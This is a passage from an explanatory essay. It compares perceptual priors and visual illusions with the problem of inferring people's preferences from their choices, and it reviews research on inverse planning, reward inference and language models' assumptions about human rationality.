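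In *Re-learning the light source prior*, Adams, Graf and Ernst (2004) trained people by letting them touch the disks they were looking at. The shapes they felt were consistent with light coming from 30° to one side of the direction each person had assumed, so some apparent bumps felt like dents. When people later judged disks by sight alone, their assumed light direction had moved toward the trained one. The training also changed their judgments in a separate lightness task, which suggests that the priors for shape and lightness are not completely independent.

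Touch turned out not to be essential. Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010), in *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, compared three kinds of training:

- One group saw the disks with one eye and then touched them.
- Another group could also touch them, but saw them in stereo throughout, which made their depth obvious.
- A third group touched nothing. Its members saw each disk in stereo only at moments when someone in the first group had touched it.

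The first and third groups learned about equally well. The second group had the most information but learned much less, with no significant change on the first day. Its members saw the right shape from the start, while the others often saw a bump and then discovered it was a dent. Adams and colleagues call this the "oops" factor and argue that people adjust a prior more readily when it has just led them to a mistake.

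Some of the learning lasted through the following week, although people spent most of that week under ordinary overhead light. They seem to have kept the new prior for the laboratory and the old one for everywhere else. Murray and Adams report in *Visual Perception and Natural Illumination* that people can learn at least two lighting priors for two different settings. However, touch doesn't always retrain sight. In *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local*, which used a different shape task, touch affected what people saw only in the area around the contact, and the effects soon faded.

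Evidence that a prior can change doesn't show that people learned it in the first place. *Bayesian cognitive science, predictive brains, and the nativism debate* points out that researchers often confuse these two questions. *Learning what to expect (in visual perception)*, a review by Seriès and Seitz (2013), reports that chickens raised with light from below interpreted shading just as other chickens did, which suggests that their prior that light comes from above is innate. In children, this prior appears by seven months of age and continues to develop until at least age ten.

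### What the surroundings teach

A prior gives the best results on average when it matches how often things occur in the observer's surroundings. Seriès and Seitz describe a study that tested whether people's prior for the orientation of lines has this property. When people couldn't see a line's tilt clearly, their judgments were biased toward horizontal and vertical. The researchers worked out what prior would produce this bias and found that it matched the distribution of edge orientations in a collection of photographs.

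In another study they describe, exposure changed a prior without any feedback. People normally expect things to move slowly, which makes them misjudge the direction of faint moving lines. After three days of watching faster lines, people made the opposite error.

Priors that suit one setting can cause errors in another. Natural light reaches a surface from many directions, while laboratory lamps are often more directional. Murray and Adams report that people under such lamps judge grays as if the light were more diffuse than it is. *A Bayesian Account of the Phantom Lighthouse Illusion* similarly uses distances measured in natural scenes to explain why people misjudge how far away a light is in the dark.

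In *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, Corney and Lotto (2007) trained 50 small neural networks to estimate the reflectance of the central surface in artificial scenes, correcting them with the true value. These scenes were the networks' only visual experience. The networks became good at the task but also developed illusions. On a scale from 0 to 1, they overestimated a gray patch by 0.36 on the darkest background and underestimated it by 0.17 on the lightest, and people's errors are also larger on dark backgrounds than on light ones.

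The networks showed White's effect, which the original MIR failed to reproduce, only when some training scenes had gapped surfaces in front of other surfaces under different light. A network's illusions therefore depended on which scenes its designers had included.

Training the networks also required the right answer for every scene, which no animal gets. Corney and Lotto suggest that the consequences of an animal's actions take the place of these answers. For example, an animal that misjudges a surface may eat something that makes it ill.

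### Learning how someone plans

For preferences, the equivalent of scene statistics would be a large record of what people want and how they act on it, and the equivalent of touch would be a later event that shows whether a guess was right. But touch is useful because it doesn't depend on the lighting, whereas the later event may come from the same fallible planner as the original behavior, as when the pantry's owner sends back a large bag of Doritos.

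*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a program can learn the planner from data. In its example, a student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. An observer who knows that people underestimate how long work takes can infer that the student wanted to finish on time, but the program would have to discover this bias for itself.

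The program represents the planner as a neural network that takes a map and a set of rewards and produces moves. It learns in two steps:

1. With the rewards fixed, it adjusts the network until the network's moves match the person's.
2. With the network fixed, it adjusts the rewards for a new map until the moves match there too.

The first step of this procedure requires known rewards. Shah and colleagues supplied them for 7,000 of 8,000 examples. In a second version, they supplied none but assumed that people plan nearly perfectly. They first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the reward estimates together.

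They tested both versions on simulated people in small mazes. Some planned perfectly, some were short-sighted or gave in to temptation, and some misjudged risks. Each kind also had a noisy version. The table gives the reward earned by acting on the inferred preferences, as a percentage of the maximum, averaged over six kinds of people in each column.

| Method | People without noise | People with noise |
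|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87 | 47 |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 75 | 85 |
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87 | 92 |
| Learned planner, assumed near-perfect at first | 87 | 86 |
| Exact formula for perfect planning | 96 | 48 |

Overall, learning the planner worked better than either fixed assumption, but Shah and colleagues call their findings mixed because a neural network only approximates planning. They conclude that this approximation hurts performance more than learning the bias helps. Their results for people without noise support this conclusion, since the exact formula did best even though most of these people were biased. For noisy people, learning the planner worked far better than the exact formula, which did not account for noise.

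The second version needed its near-perfect starting point. Without it, the program earned almost no reward or slightly less than none, because it couldn't distinguish people who pursue rewards from people who avoid the opposite rewards. Yet this program predicted behavior best, so choosing a method by its predictions would have meant choosing one of the worst at inferring what people want. In new mazes it predicted 72% of a perfect planner's moves, compared with 64% for the version with the good starting point. The exact formula predicted only 26%, although the rewards it inferred for that planner earned 98% of the maximum. All these accuracies are low partly because several moves are often equally good.

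Both versions also assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, since people probably have different biases in different areas of life.

### Going straight to the reward

If known rewards are available, a program doesn't have to learn a planner at all. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, trained networks to go directly from behavior to reward, much as other researchers train networks to go from images to reflectance. The training minimizes

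$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(g(s, f(\tau_1,\dots,\tau_N)) - R(s)\big)^2\Big].$$

The network *f* condenses *N* records of a person's behavior, τ₁ to τ*ₙ*, into a summary. The network *g* uses the summary to predict the reward in a situation *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the true reward there.

A program trained to minimize squared error does best by predicting the average. Suppose 70% of the people in the training data who made a certain gesture wanted the red cup and 30% wanted the blue one. If the right cup is worth 1 and the wrong cup 0, the program learns to value the red cup at 0.7 and the blue at 0.3 after that gesture. A robot that fetches the red cup does as well as anyone could from the gesture alone, but it still brings three people in ten the wrong cup.

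Schwarzer and colleagues prove this in general. With unlimited data, the inferred rewards approach the average of the true rewards given the behavior, and acting on them earns the highest expected reward that the behavior makes possible. The proof assumes that the networks can represent the right answer, that training finds it, and that new people behave like those in the training data. If most people who made the gesture in a new town wanted the blue cup, the robot would still fetch the red one.

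This result is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because the labels supply information that behavior lacks. In one test, a simulated robot arm always reached for the mirror image of its real goal. An observer with no labels could conclude that the arm was reaching for its real goal, but the program could learn from its labeled examples that the goal was on the other side.

In another test, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but the recorded behavior only showed the arm reaching toward the target. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the target on average, and one trained on the true rewards closed 90%. Methods that imitated the reaching or treated it as good performance of the task made no progress.

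The program needs many labels for hard tasks. The table shows how much of the distance robots closed after the program watched an arm circle the wrong place.

| Training data | Reaching | Picking up and placing |
|---|---|---|
| 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labels each | 93% | 78% |
| 80 tasks, 10,000 labels each | 81% | 50% |
| 80 tasks, 100 labels each | 50% | 2% |
| True rewards, for comparison | 96% | 90% |

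When the labels didn't cover every situation a robot might explore, the program sometimes gave high rewards to useless situations, and the robot learned to seek them. Schwarzer and colleagues also ran a version of their program on Shah and colleagues' mazes. For every kind of simulated person, it did at least as well as the learned planner with known rewards.

### Learning from educated guesses

A language model that books flights has to learn a new user's preferences from a few choices. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested this with simulated users. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, then learned which one the user had chosen. The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and each user had one of 624 possible sets of preferences.

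With so few possibilities, a simple program can apply Bayes' rule exactly. This "Bayesian Assistant" starts by treating all 624 sets as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every choice. The language models did much worse, and most hardly improved after the first round. They were from 2024 and 2025, including Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, so the comparison doesn't show how well today's models would do.

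Qiu and colleagues then trained three small models on records of flight bookings. Some copies learned from an "oracle" that always recommended the flight the user wanted. Others learned from the Bayesian Assistant, which was often wrong in the early rounds. Both kinds of training helped a great deal, but training on the Bayesian Assistant helped more. This is probably because the right answer in the first round depends on facts about the user that nobody could know yet, while the Assistant's guess shows what to conclude from the choices so far.

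After this training, the models agreed with the Assistant about 80% of the time. They also became more sensitive to how informative a choice was. For instance, when two flights differ only in price, the user's choice is direct evidence of their price preference.

The skill transferred to flights described by as few as two or as many as eight features, to hotels, and to an online shop with real products, where it would be hard to write down every possible preference. In the shop, the models trained on flights did much better than untrained ones, though not as well as models trained on shopping. The skill is a way of updating beliefs, so a designer might be able to teach it where preferences are known and use it where they are not.

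After five rounds, accuracy had approached 80% for simulated users, but it was substantially lower for 500 real people, even with the Bayesian Assistant. The participants first stated how much they cared about each feature, then often chose flights that didn't match what they had said. The untrained models did well from the first round because they started with a prior that people like cheap flights, but they didn't improve. The models taught by the Assistant improved and ended up more accurate than the Assistant itself. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to the models' greater tolerance of inconsistent choices.

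### When the labels are wrong

The disks in the touch experiments were virtual, like Ernst and Banks's raised bar, so the experimenters could give them any shape. People's lighting priors still shifted toward a direction that was wrong outside the laboratory. A program that learns preferences from labels will learn the errors in those labels just as readily.

If each label is the true reward plus an error, then a program like Schwarzer and colleagues' learns

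$$\mathbb{E}[\text{label}\mid\text{behavior}]=\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}\mid\text{behavior}]+\mathbb{E}[\text{error}\mid\text{behavior}].$$

Random errors average out with enough data, but systematic ones don't. Suppose the makers of the smart pantry ask thousands of owners how much they value salad. Frequent snackers value it at 2 but say 6 out of guilt, while keen cooks value it at 5 and say so. The pantry's model will wrongly link snacking with valuing salad more. If everyone exaggerated equally, the error would do less damage because the two groups would stay in the right order.

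Schwarzer and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their labels from simulators, and they describe learning from estimated rewards as an open problem. The flight study shows why it is difficult. When someone says price matters most and then picks an expensive flight, either the statement or the choice could serve as the label. Again, deciding which to trust requires a normative assumption, and a program trained on the labels will apply that assumption to everyone.

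Researchers can avoid relying on what people say by assigning them a goal, such as landing the spacecraft in *Lunar Lander*, but assigned goals seldom expose people to temptation. The program might also learn habits that people have only in experiments, just as the retrained light prior seemed not to carry over outside the laboratory. The assigned goal is also the true reward only if participants adopt it. Someone who mainly wants to finish the session and collect the payment may rush, and the program will then wrongly learn that people trying to land the spacecraft tend to be careless.

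## What do people and language models assume about others' choices?

People guess each other's wants without labeled examples to learn from, so they must already make some assumptions about how wants lead to actions. To study these assumptions, psychologists show people ambiguous behavior and work out which assumptions would lead to the conclusions people draw. Vision scientists used a similar method to study the expectation that light comes from above.

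### A dot in a maze

A woman walking down the street pauses, turns and runs the other way. She may have changed her mind about where she was going. She may have dropped off a letter and be rushing to her next errand, or she may just be erratic. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, begin with this example and compare it with vision. If vision is "inverse graphics", they argue, then understanding an action is *inverse planning*, which means running a model of how people plan backward to find the goals behind what they did. Both problems are ill-posed, and solving this one takes strong prior knowledge of what goals and beliefs people can have. In their model,

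$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{actions, environment}) \;\propto\; P(\text{actions} \mid \text{goal, environment})\;P(\text{goal} \mid \text{environment}).$$

The first term on the right comes from noisy rationality. The agent incurs a small penalty for each step until it reaches its goal, so short routes are more probable than long ones. The second term is the prior over goals, and Baker and colleagues wanted to find out what form it takes in people.

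In their first experiment, 16 people watched dots move through small mazes with three marked goals and a wall. Each animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each goal was. When the wall was solid, a dot going around it was on the shortest route to both goal A and goal B, and people rated the two about equally. When the wall had a gap, they rated B lower while the dot was still going around it, because a dot heading for B would have cut through the gap.

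Baker and colleagues compared several priors. If an agent has one fixed goal, the running woman can only be careless. Other priors let the goal change along the way or let the agent stop at a subgoal first. They also tested a simple rule that ignored planning and used only the goal the dot had last moved toward. In this experiment, the prior with changing goals matched people's ratings best, with the goal having a one-in-four chance of changing after each move. At that rate, a goal lasts through four moves only about a third of the time, so recent moves count for more than early ones. These goals are short-lived aims, so the result doesn't show that people expect lasting tastes to change as often.

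Baker and colleagues told people that the dots were intelligent aliens, each moving toward a goal. These instructions supplied part of the prior, so the experiment tested how people weigh goals, not whether they look for goals unprompted. Infants do seem to look for them unprompted. In earlier studies that Baker and colleagues review, babies of six to twelve months watched shapes move around obstacles and could infer the surroundings, the movement or the goal from the other two.

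### Forty-seven bags of candy

Preferences vary in strength, unlike a goal in a maze, which is just a place. *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017) gives the example of someone who orders a boxed lunch with an eggplant sandwich and a cookie. This person may love eggplant if no other box has it, but may have chosen the box for the cookie if no other box has one.

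*Inverse decision-making* handles such cases by using a model of how people choose to infer their preferences from their choices. Jern and colleagues add up the values of the items in each option, assume noisy rationality, and apply Bayes' rule. In a small example, every candy is worth either 1 or 2, with a 40% prior chance of being worth 2. Someone who values candy X at 2 and candy A at 1 picks X over A 73% of the time, while someone with the opposite values picks X 27% of the time. Seeing a person pick X therefore raises the chance that X is worth 2 to them. The table shows by how much for four different choices.

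| Bag chosen | Bags passed up | Chance that X is worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A and X | one with B and X | 40% |
| A and X | one with B | 45% |
| X | one with A | 51% |
| X | one with A, another with B | 56% |

The first choice reveals nothing about X because both bags contain it. In the last, X beat two rivals on its own.

To test whether people reason this way, Jern and colleagues printed 47 choices on cards. In each choice, the chosen bag of candy contained X. The cards covered every distinct choice with up to five kinds of candy, except repetitive or uninformative ones. Forty-three students ranked the cards by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked X. Another 42 students did the task with electric shocks to different parts of the body instead of candy, judging how well the chooser tolerated shock X.

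For candy, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.98 with the students' average ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. Both gave the top rank to the card on which someone took a single X over a bag of four other candies. Simpler rules did worse. Ranking the cards by how surprising each choice was gave a correlation of 0.74. This rule fails when someone picks one of four bags that all contain X, because the choice is surprising but doesn't reveal whether they like X. Ranking the cards by how probable the choice would be if X were the favorite gave a correlation of −0.51. Under this rule, taking the only bag on offer counts as very strong evidence that X is the favorite, since someone who loves X would certainly take it.

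For shocks, the correlation was 0.90 or 0.93, depending on whether the model ranked cards by the tolerance for X or by the chance that X was the most tolerable shock. The students also agreed less with one another. In *Evaluating the inverse decision-making approach to preference learning*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp grouped 29 of the students by how similar their rankings were. Eight students mostly ranked cards by the tolerance for X, 12 mostly ranked them by the chance that X was the most tolerable, and nine seemed to rely on surface features such as the number of shocks in the chosen set.

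The choosers on the cards were imaginary, so a correlation of 0.98 shows that students reason as the model does, but can't show that they would be right about real people. It is also weak evidence of how much carelessness they allow for, because the model ranks the cards in much the same order over a range of noise levels. In a later experiment, Jern and colleagues found that people don't expect others to be perfect maximizers. The human prior therefore looks a lot like noisy rationality, and shares its weakness when a person's mistakes are systematic.

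### An essay on Castro

Nobody told the candy choosers which bag to take. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) tested what observers conclude about someone who has been told what to do. Jones and Harris gave 51 Duke University students a short exam essay about Castro's Cuba, supposedly by a student at another university. The essay either defended or criticized Castro, and the exam question either let the writer choose a side or assigned one. The readers then estimated the writer's true attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly for him). Their own attitudes averaged 32.

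| | Essay for Castro | Essay against Castro | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| The instructor chose the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

The readers made some allowance for the instructor's choice, since it halved the difference between the attitudes they inferred from the two essays. But they still thought a student told to defend Castro was much more favorable to him than one told to criticize him. Jones and Harris wondered whether some readers had missed the instructions or doubted the cover story, so they ran two more experiments and found the same tendency. They concluded that people take the situation into account, but perhaps less than a rational analysis would require.

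Psychologists now call this tendency *correspondence bias*, because observers infer an attitude that corresponds to the behavior. It is also called the *fundamental attribution error*, a name that includes the explanation that people underestimate how strongly situations influence behavior. The instructor's influence is like the light from a lamp. An observer who doesn't allow enough for a bright lamp sees a gray card as too pale, and Jones and Harris's readers similarly seem to have mistaken some of the instructor's influence for the writer's opinion. In Heider's terms, they attributed an effect of the medium to the thing.

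### Was it an error?

Readers who ignored the instructor's choice entirely would have kept the difference at about 42 points. The usual reading of the experiment takes the correct difference to be zero. Walker, Smith and Vul (2015), in *The "Fundamental Attribution Error" is rational in an uncertain world*, object that zero would be correct only if everybody obeyed such instructions. They treat the situation as a push of strength *s* that adds to the person's disposition *d*:

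$$\ln\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = s + d$$

One example is a museum with a donation jar. If 73% of visitors donate when nobody is watching, the average disposition is 1. If 92% donate when a guard is watching, the guard adds a push of 1.5. A visitor who donates in front of the guard is still a little more likely to be generous, because the stingiest visitors don't donate even then.

The formula for light has the same shape once we take logarithms:

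$$\ln(\text{luminance}) = \ln(\text{reflectance}) + \ln(\text{illumination})$$

A card's luminance is still evidence about its reflectance when we know how bright the lamp is. It stops being evidence only in an overexposed photograph, where the light is so strong that every surface comes out white. Similarly, if nobody could disobey the instruction, the essays would not be evidence of their writers' views.

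A simplified version of Walker and colleagues' model shows how much difference this makes. Suppose 30% of students support Castro, and students on both sides write for their own side 88% of the time when given a free choice. Suppose also that a neutral student would follow the instruction 88% of the time. The table gives the chance that the writer supports Castro.

| | After an essay for Castro | After an essay against Castro |
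|---|---|---|
| Free choice | 76% | 5% |
| Instruction that pushes | 46% | 18% |
| Instruction that nobody can resist | 30% | 30% |

The middle row resembles what Jones and Harris found. With these numbers, an opponent told to write an essay defending Castro would obey only half the time, while a supporter would nearly always obey, so the essay is some evidence that its writer supports him.

*Reconsidering the "Bias" in "The Correspondence Bias"* (Walker, Smith and Vul, 2022) supports the assumption that instructions are weak by citing a study in which fewer than 70% of students agreed to write an essay for a controversial school policy. An exam question probably exerts more pressure than that request did. Walker and colleagues also chose the strengths in their model themselves, so they showed that a rational reader could produce the pattern, not that Jones and Harris's readers were rational.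 They describe better evidence from a 1995 replication by Michael Morris and Richard Larrick, who asked readers how likely people on each side would be to write such an essay, with and without instructions. The readers' conclusions about the writer were consistent with their own answers.

That finding counters the claim that people reason badly, but their prior may still be wrong. Readers who underestimate how much instructions influence a writer can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still misjudge the writer, just as people in a laboratory with a directional lamp misjudge grays because they expect more diffuse light.

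Some evidence also suggests that people attribute behavior partly to whichever cause they can't see, rather than having a special tendency to blame character. In a 1982 experiment by George Quattrone, people already knew an essay writer's opinion, which was enough to explain the essay, yet they inferred that the situation had pushed the writer too. *Blame the Player and the Game* reports a similar symmetry between situation and disposition in a bucket-toss task that varied the strength of each separately.

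Walker and colleagues mention an objection by John Sabini and others that further complicates preference inference: situations often affect behavior through what people want. A student who defends Castro on an exam may want to please the instructor more than to express an opinion. The essay then reveals a real preference, though not one about Castro.

### Gambles, people and monkeys

Language models learn from a large amount of text in which people explain each other's behavior, so they may have picked up human assumptions about how others choose. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested five models on predicting choices from known payoffs and on inferring preferences from known choices.

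The first test used real people's choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. Liu and colleagues used 9,831 of these problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They compared the models' predictions with the real choices and with the simple rule of taking the gamble with the higher *expected value*, the probability-weighted average payoff. The second test used Jern and colleagues' 47 choices. Ranking them all at once was too hard for GPT-4-Turbo, so every model compared them in pairs, which takes 1,081 comparisons for a full ranking.

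The table shows correlations for models that reasoned step by step in writing before they answered.

| Model | Predicted gambles and expected value | Predicted gambles and real choices | Candy rankings and people's rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 |

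People's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with expected value, but GPT-4o predicted that people would almost always choose the option with the highest expected value. When Liu and colleagues asked it to choose as a person would, its choices were nearly as rational as its predictions, with a correlation of 0.90. When they asked it to predict monkeys' choices, its answers were less rational and closer to what people choose.

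Written reasoning made most of the models more rational but not much better at predicting people's choices. GPT-4-Turbo's correlation with expected value rose from 0.41 to 0.93, but its correlation with real choices rose only from 0.60 to 0.64, and its average squared error got slightly worse. Without written reasoning, its answers sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all.

"Rational" here means only maximizing expected value. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $11 gives up 50 cents of expected value, but may dislike risk. Deciding whether that is a taste or a mistake requires a normative assumption. Either way, GPT-4o's forecasts were wrong, and an observer who relied on them would misread cautious people.

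In the candy test, GPT-4o's answers matched people's even more closely than they matched the rational models'. The difference was larger for shocks, where its answers had a correlation of 0.87 with people's rankings and at most 0.74 with any rational model's. Liu and colleagues suggest that people and language models may share some shortcuts. The original experiment may have been in the language models' training data, but they argue that this didn't help the models, because the new test shuffled the items and used a different format.

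They conclude that language models match how people expect others to choose rather than how people actually choose. The evidence about what people expect is weaker. The students in Jern and colleagues' study ranked candy choices as a noisily rational observer would, but they weren't asked to predict the gambles, and people in the later experiment didn't expect others to choose perfectly. People may expect others to be more rational than they are, but still less rational than GPT-4o predicts.

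### What newer tests add

Liu and colleagues ran the preference tests in April and May 2024, and much stronger models have come out since. The studies from 2026 test related abilities, and several still use GPT-4o.

Liu and colleagues suggest that a language model has a single consistent picture of human choice, which it uses both to predict people's choices and to draw inferences from them. Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) tested for such a picture in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*. *Theory of mind* is the ability to understand others in terms of their beliefs and wants, and Muchovej and colleagues take it to require a causal model of how those states produce behavior. GPT-4o came close to human judgments on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one. Its predictions of what people would do also often failed to fit its inferences about their states of mind.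 GPT-4o looked rational on average in Liu and colleagues' two separate tests, but a model can do that without its predictions and inferences being consistent with each other.

Later models reason better about other people's beliefs. A study in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) asked models where a person would look for an object that was no longer where the person believed it to be. GPT-5 gave nearly 100% to the place that fit the false belief, regardless of reasoning effort, while GPT-4o gave that place 43% in one condition and about 77% in others. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) set a harder task, in which models had to plan actions, rather than use conversation, to lead others to particular beliefs. GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks and outperformed the human participants.

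Shrestha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Infer Human Actions and Motives?*, had several recent models predict players' moves in simple games. The models' accuracy was close to people's, but it didn't improve over the rounds as people's did. The models also failed to recognize a player's motives, such as greed or a dislike of risk, and couldn't apply what they had seen to the same player in a different game. A model can evidently predict moves well without identifying the wants behind them, as Shah and colleagues' program also did in the mazes.

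*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found that models that write out their reasoning still maximize expected gains by default in their own choices. This makes it plausible that they also predict that people will do so, but the result doesn't test their predictions about people. It is therefore unclear from this evidence whether the newest models still overestimate human rationality.

### The closed restaurant

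Instead of training a language model to update its beliefs better, as Qiu and colleagues did, a designer can leave the updating to a separate program. Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, combined GPT-4o with the method of Baker and colleagues:

1. GPT-4o lists possible preferences, which start out equally likely.
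2. At each step, it estimates how probable each action would be under each preference.
3. After the person acts, the program applies Bayes' rule to these estimates.

The first step removes a limitation of earlier inverse planning programs, whose designers had to write out the possible preferences in advance.

In one test, a diner walks past an open Chinese restaurant and an open Mexican one toward a Japanese restaurant, which comes into view only from the last room. It is closed, so the diner goes back and eats at the Chinese restaurant. This suggests that the diner likes Japanese food best, then Chinese, then Mexican. The combined program gave this ranking a probability of 48.4%, out of 20 possible preferences. GPT-4o alone gave it 11.9% with step-by-step reasoning and 1.2% without. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the diner turned back anyway, the combined program gave the same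 ranking 0.3%.

Two other prompting methods, which had GPT-4o reason and reflect repeatedly, made it more confident that the diner preferred Chinese food. With these methods, GPT-4o inferred the preference from the final choice without accounting for the closed door, much as a reader might assume an essay expresses its writer's views without considering the exam question.

The combined program applies Bayes' rule correctly, but its forward model still comes from GPT-4o. If GPT-4o predicts more rational choices than people actually make, the program's inferences will consistently reflect that error. The restaurant test couldn't reveal such an error because the diner behaved sensibly.

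### When both readers are wrong

Researchers often test programs that infer preferences against human judgment, because nobody can measure preferences directly. But a program can agree with people because both make the same assumption, even if that assumption is false.

Suppose someone pays $30 to insure a ring against a 10% risk of losing it. An observer who assumes that people go by expected value will conclude that the ring is worth at least $300 to its owner, because 10% of $300 is $30. But people often pay more than the expected loss to avoid a small risk, so this owner might value the ring at $200. If a language model estimates $300, a human reviewer who also assumes that people go by expected value will approve the answer, and so will a hundred reviewers who share that assumption.

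Training could strengthen this kind of agreement. Liu and colleagues suggest that when people rate a model's answers, they may reward answers that match what they expect of others, so the model would learn those expectations rather than how people actually behave. In their study, comparing GPT-4o with human observers gave a correlation of 0.97 and did not reveal the model's error, which appeared only when they compared its predictions with what people had chosen.

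## When do reasonable assumptions produce false preferences?

If an observer values the ring at $300 because its owner paid $30 to insure it, the observer is applying a rule that works for many other purchases but fails for insurance. Nothing in the purchase itself shows that the rule fails. Visual illusions arise in much the same way. Corney and Lotto define an illusion as a case in which an image's true source differs from its most likely source.

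### A shadow, a faint pattern and a dress

In Edward Adelson's checker-shadow figure, a cylinder casts a soft shadow across a checkerboard. A dark check outside the shadow and a light check inside it have the same luminance in the picture, but the one inside the shadow looks much lighter. As with the gray patch, a darker surface in bright light and a lighter one in dim light can send the same amount of light to the eye.

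On the website of the MIT Perceptual Science Group, Adelson explains that people see the dim region as a shadow because its edge is fuzzy and the object casting it is in view. The corners where four checks meet suggest paint instead, a clue that Kobayashi and Kitaoka also built into their version of MIR. Adelson regards the figure as a success for the visual system, which is a poor light meter but has the more important job of working out what objects are like. People are right about the board in the picture and go wrong only if asked about the luminance or the ink on the page.

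Some of this processing may happen as early as the retina. MIT News' *Study sheds light on a classic visual illusion* describes evidence that simultaneous contrast depends on brightness estimates made there. However, the Illusions Index's *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion* notes that local contrast can't fully explain the checker-shadow figure, because cues to depth and transparency can change how light a surface looks while the light reaching the eye stays nearly the same.

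In the second illusion, people do misjudge the scene. A low-contrast pattern seems to move more slowly than a high-contrast one at the same speed. *Motion Illusions as Optimal Percepts* (Weiss, Simoncelli and Adelson, 2002) explains this by assuming that measurements of motion are noisy and that slow motion is more common than fast motion. When contrast is low, the measurement is less reliable, so the expectation of slow motion has more influence. The same model explains why a thin, low-contrast rhombus moving horizontally can seem to move diagonally.

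The third case is the 2015 photograph of a dress. The real dress is blue and black, but many people see it as white and gold. Suppose a pale stripe in the photograph sends the eye 1.5 times as much blue light as red. If the light on the dress has the same ratio, the fabric reflects both colors equally and is white. If the light is yellowish, with only 0.75 times as much blue as red, the fabric reflects twice as much blue as red and is blue. The photograph gives few clues about the lighting, so people rely on their own assumptions. In a survey of more than 13,000 people, Pascal Wallisch (2017) found that those who thought the dress was in shadow were more likely to see it as white and gold.

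Two analysts could disagree about a person's behavior in the same way. If one assumes late-night choices are careless and the other assumes they are sincere, they can study the same record and confidently reach opposite conclusions.

### Why noise strengthens the pull of the prior

The motion illusion follows from the cue combination formula, with the prior as the second cue. Let *x* be a measurement with noise variance ν², and let the prior be a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Weighting each by its inverse variance gives

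$$\hat{s}=\frac{x/\nu^2+\mu/\sigma^2}{1/\nu^2+1/\sigma^2}=\beta x+(1-\beta)\mu, \qquad \beta=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\nu^2}.$$

The estimate is pulled from the measurement toward the prior mean μ, which statisticians call *shrinkage*. With no noise, β is 1 and the prior has no effect. As the noise grows, β falls toward 0 and the estimate moves toward μ.

Suppose the prior for speed has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 degrees per second. If the measurement of a bold pattern has a typical error of 5, then β = 100/125 = 0.8, and a pattern moving at 10 appears on average to move at 8. If the typical error for a faint pattern is 10, β falls to 0.5 and the same motion appears on average to be 5.

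This bias is worth having because it halves the average squared error, from 100 for an observer who takes each faint measurement at face value to 50. The benefit depends on the true speed, though. At a speed of 10 the average squared error is also 50, but at 30 it is 250, far worse than without shrinkage. With these numbers, shrinkage helps at speeds below about 17, which covers 92% of the motions in this imaginary world, and increases the error on the few faster ones.

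Corney and Lotto use a similar argument to explain why their networks made larger errors on dark backgrounds. On a scale where a perfect white in full light has a luminance of 1, a luminance of 0.7 limits the reflectance to between 0.7 and 1. A luminance of 0.1 allows anything from 0.1 to 1, so past experience has more influence on the answer.

Noise can bias estimates toward the prior or away from it, depending on its source. Jeon, Choi and Kwon (2025) review evidence for this in *Attractive and Repulsive Perceptual Biases Naturally Emerge in Generative Adversarial Inference*. A degraded image pulls estimates toward common values, but noise inside the observer, from a brief glimpse or a fading memory, can push them away. One explanation is that the brain represents common values more finely than rare ones, which makes the effect of internal noise lopsided. Jeon, Choi and Kwon trained a network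 on striped patches that were mostly near horizontal or vertical. Noise in the images biased its estimates toward those orientations, while noise in its internal code biased them away. Correcting for shrinkage without knowing the source of the noise may therefore move an estimate in the wrong direction.

### Mistaking noise for a dislike of risk

Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, apply the mathematics of shrinkage to money. They start from evidence that people have an imprecise sense of number. When people estimate how many dots are in a cloud without counting, their estimates vary more for larger numbers of dots, and they tend to overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. Written numbers seem to activate a similar sense of size. Khaw and colleagues suggest that people rely on a rough impression of the amounts when a gamble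 is too awkward to work out exactly, though they don't think anyone would take $20 over $22 by mistake.

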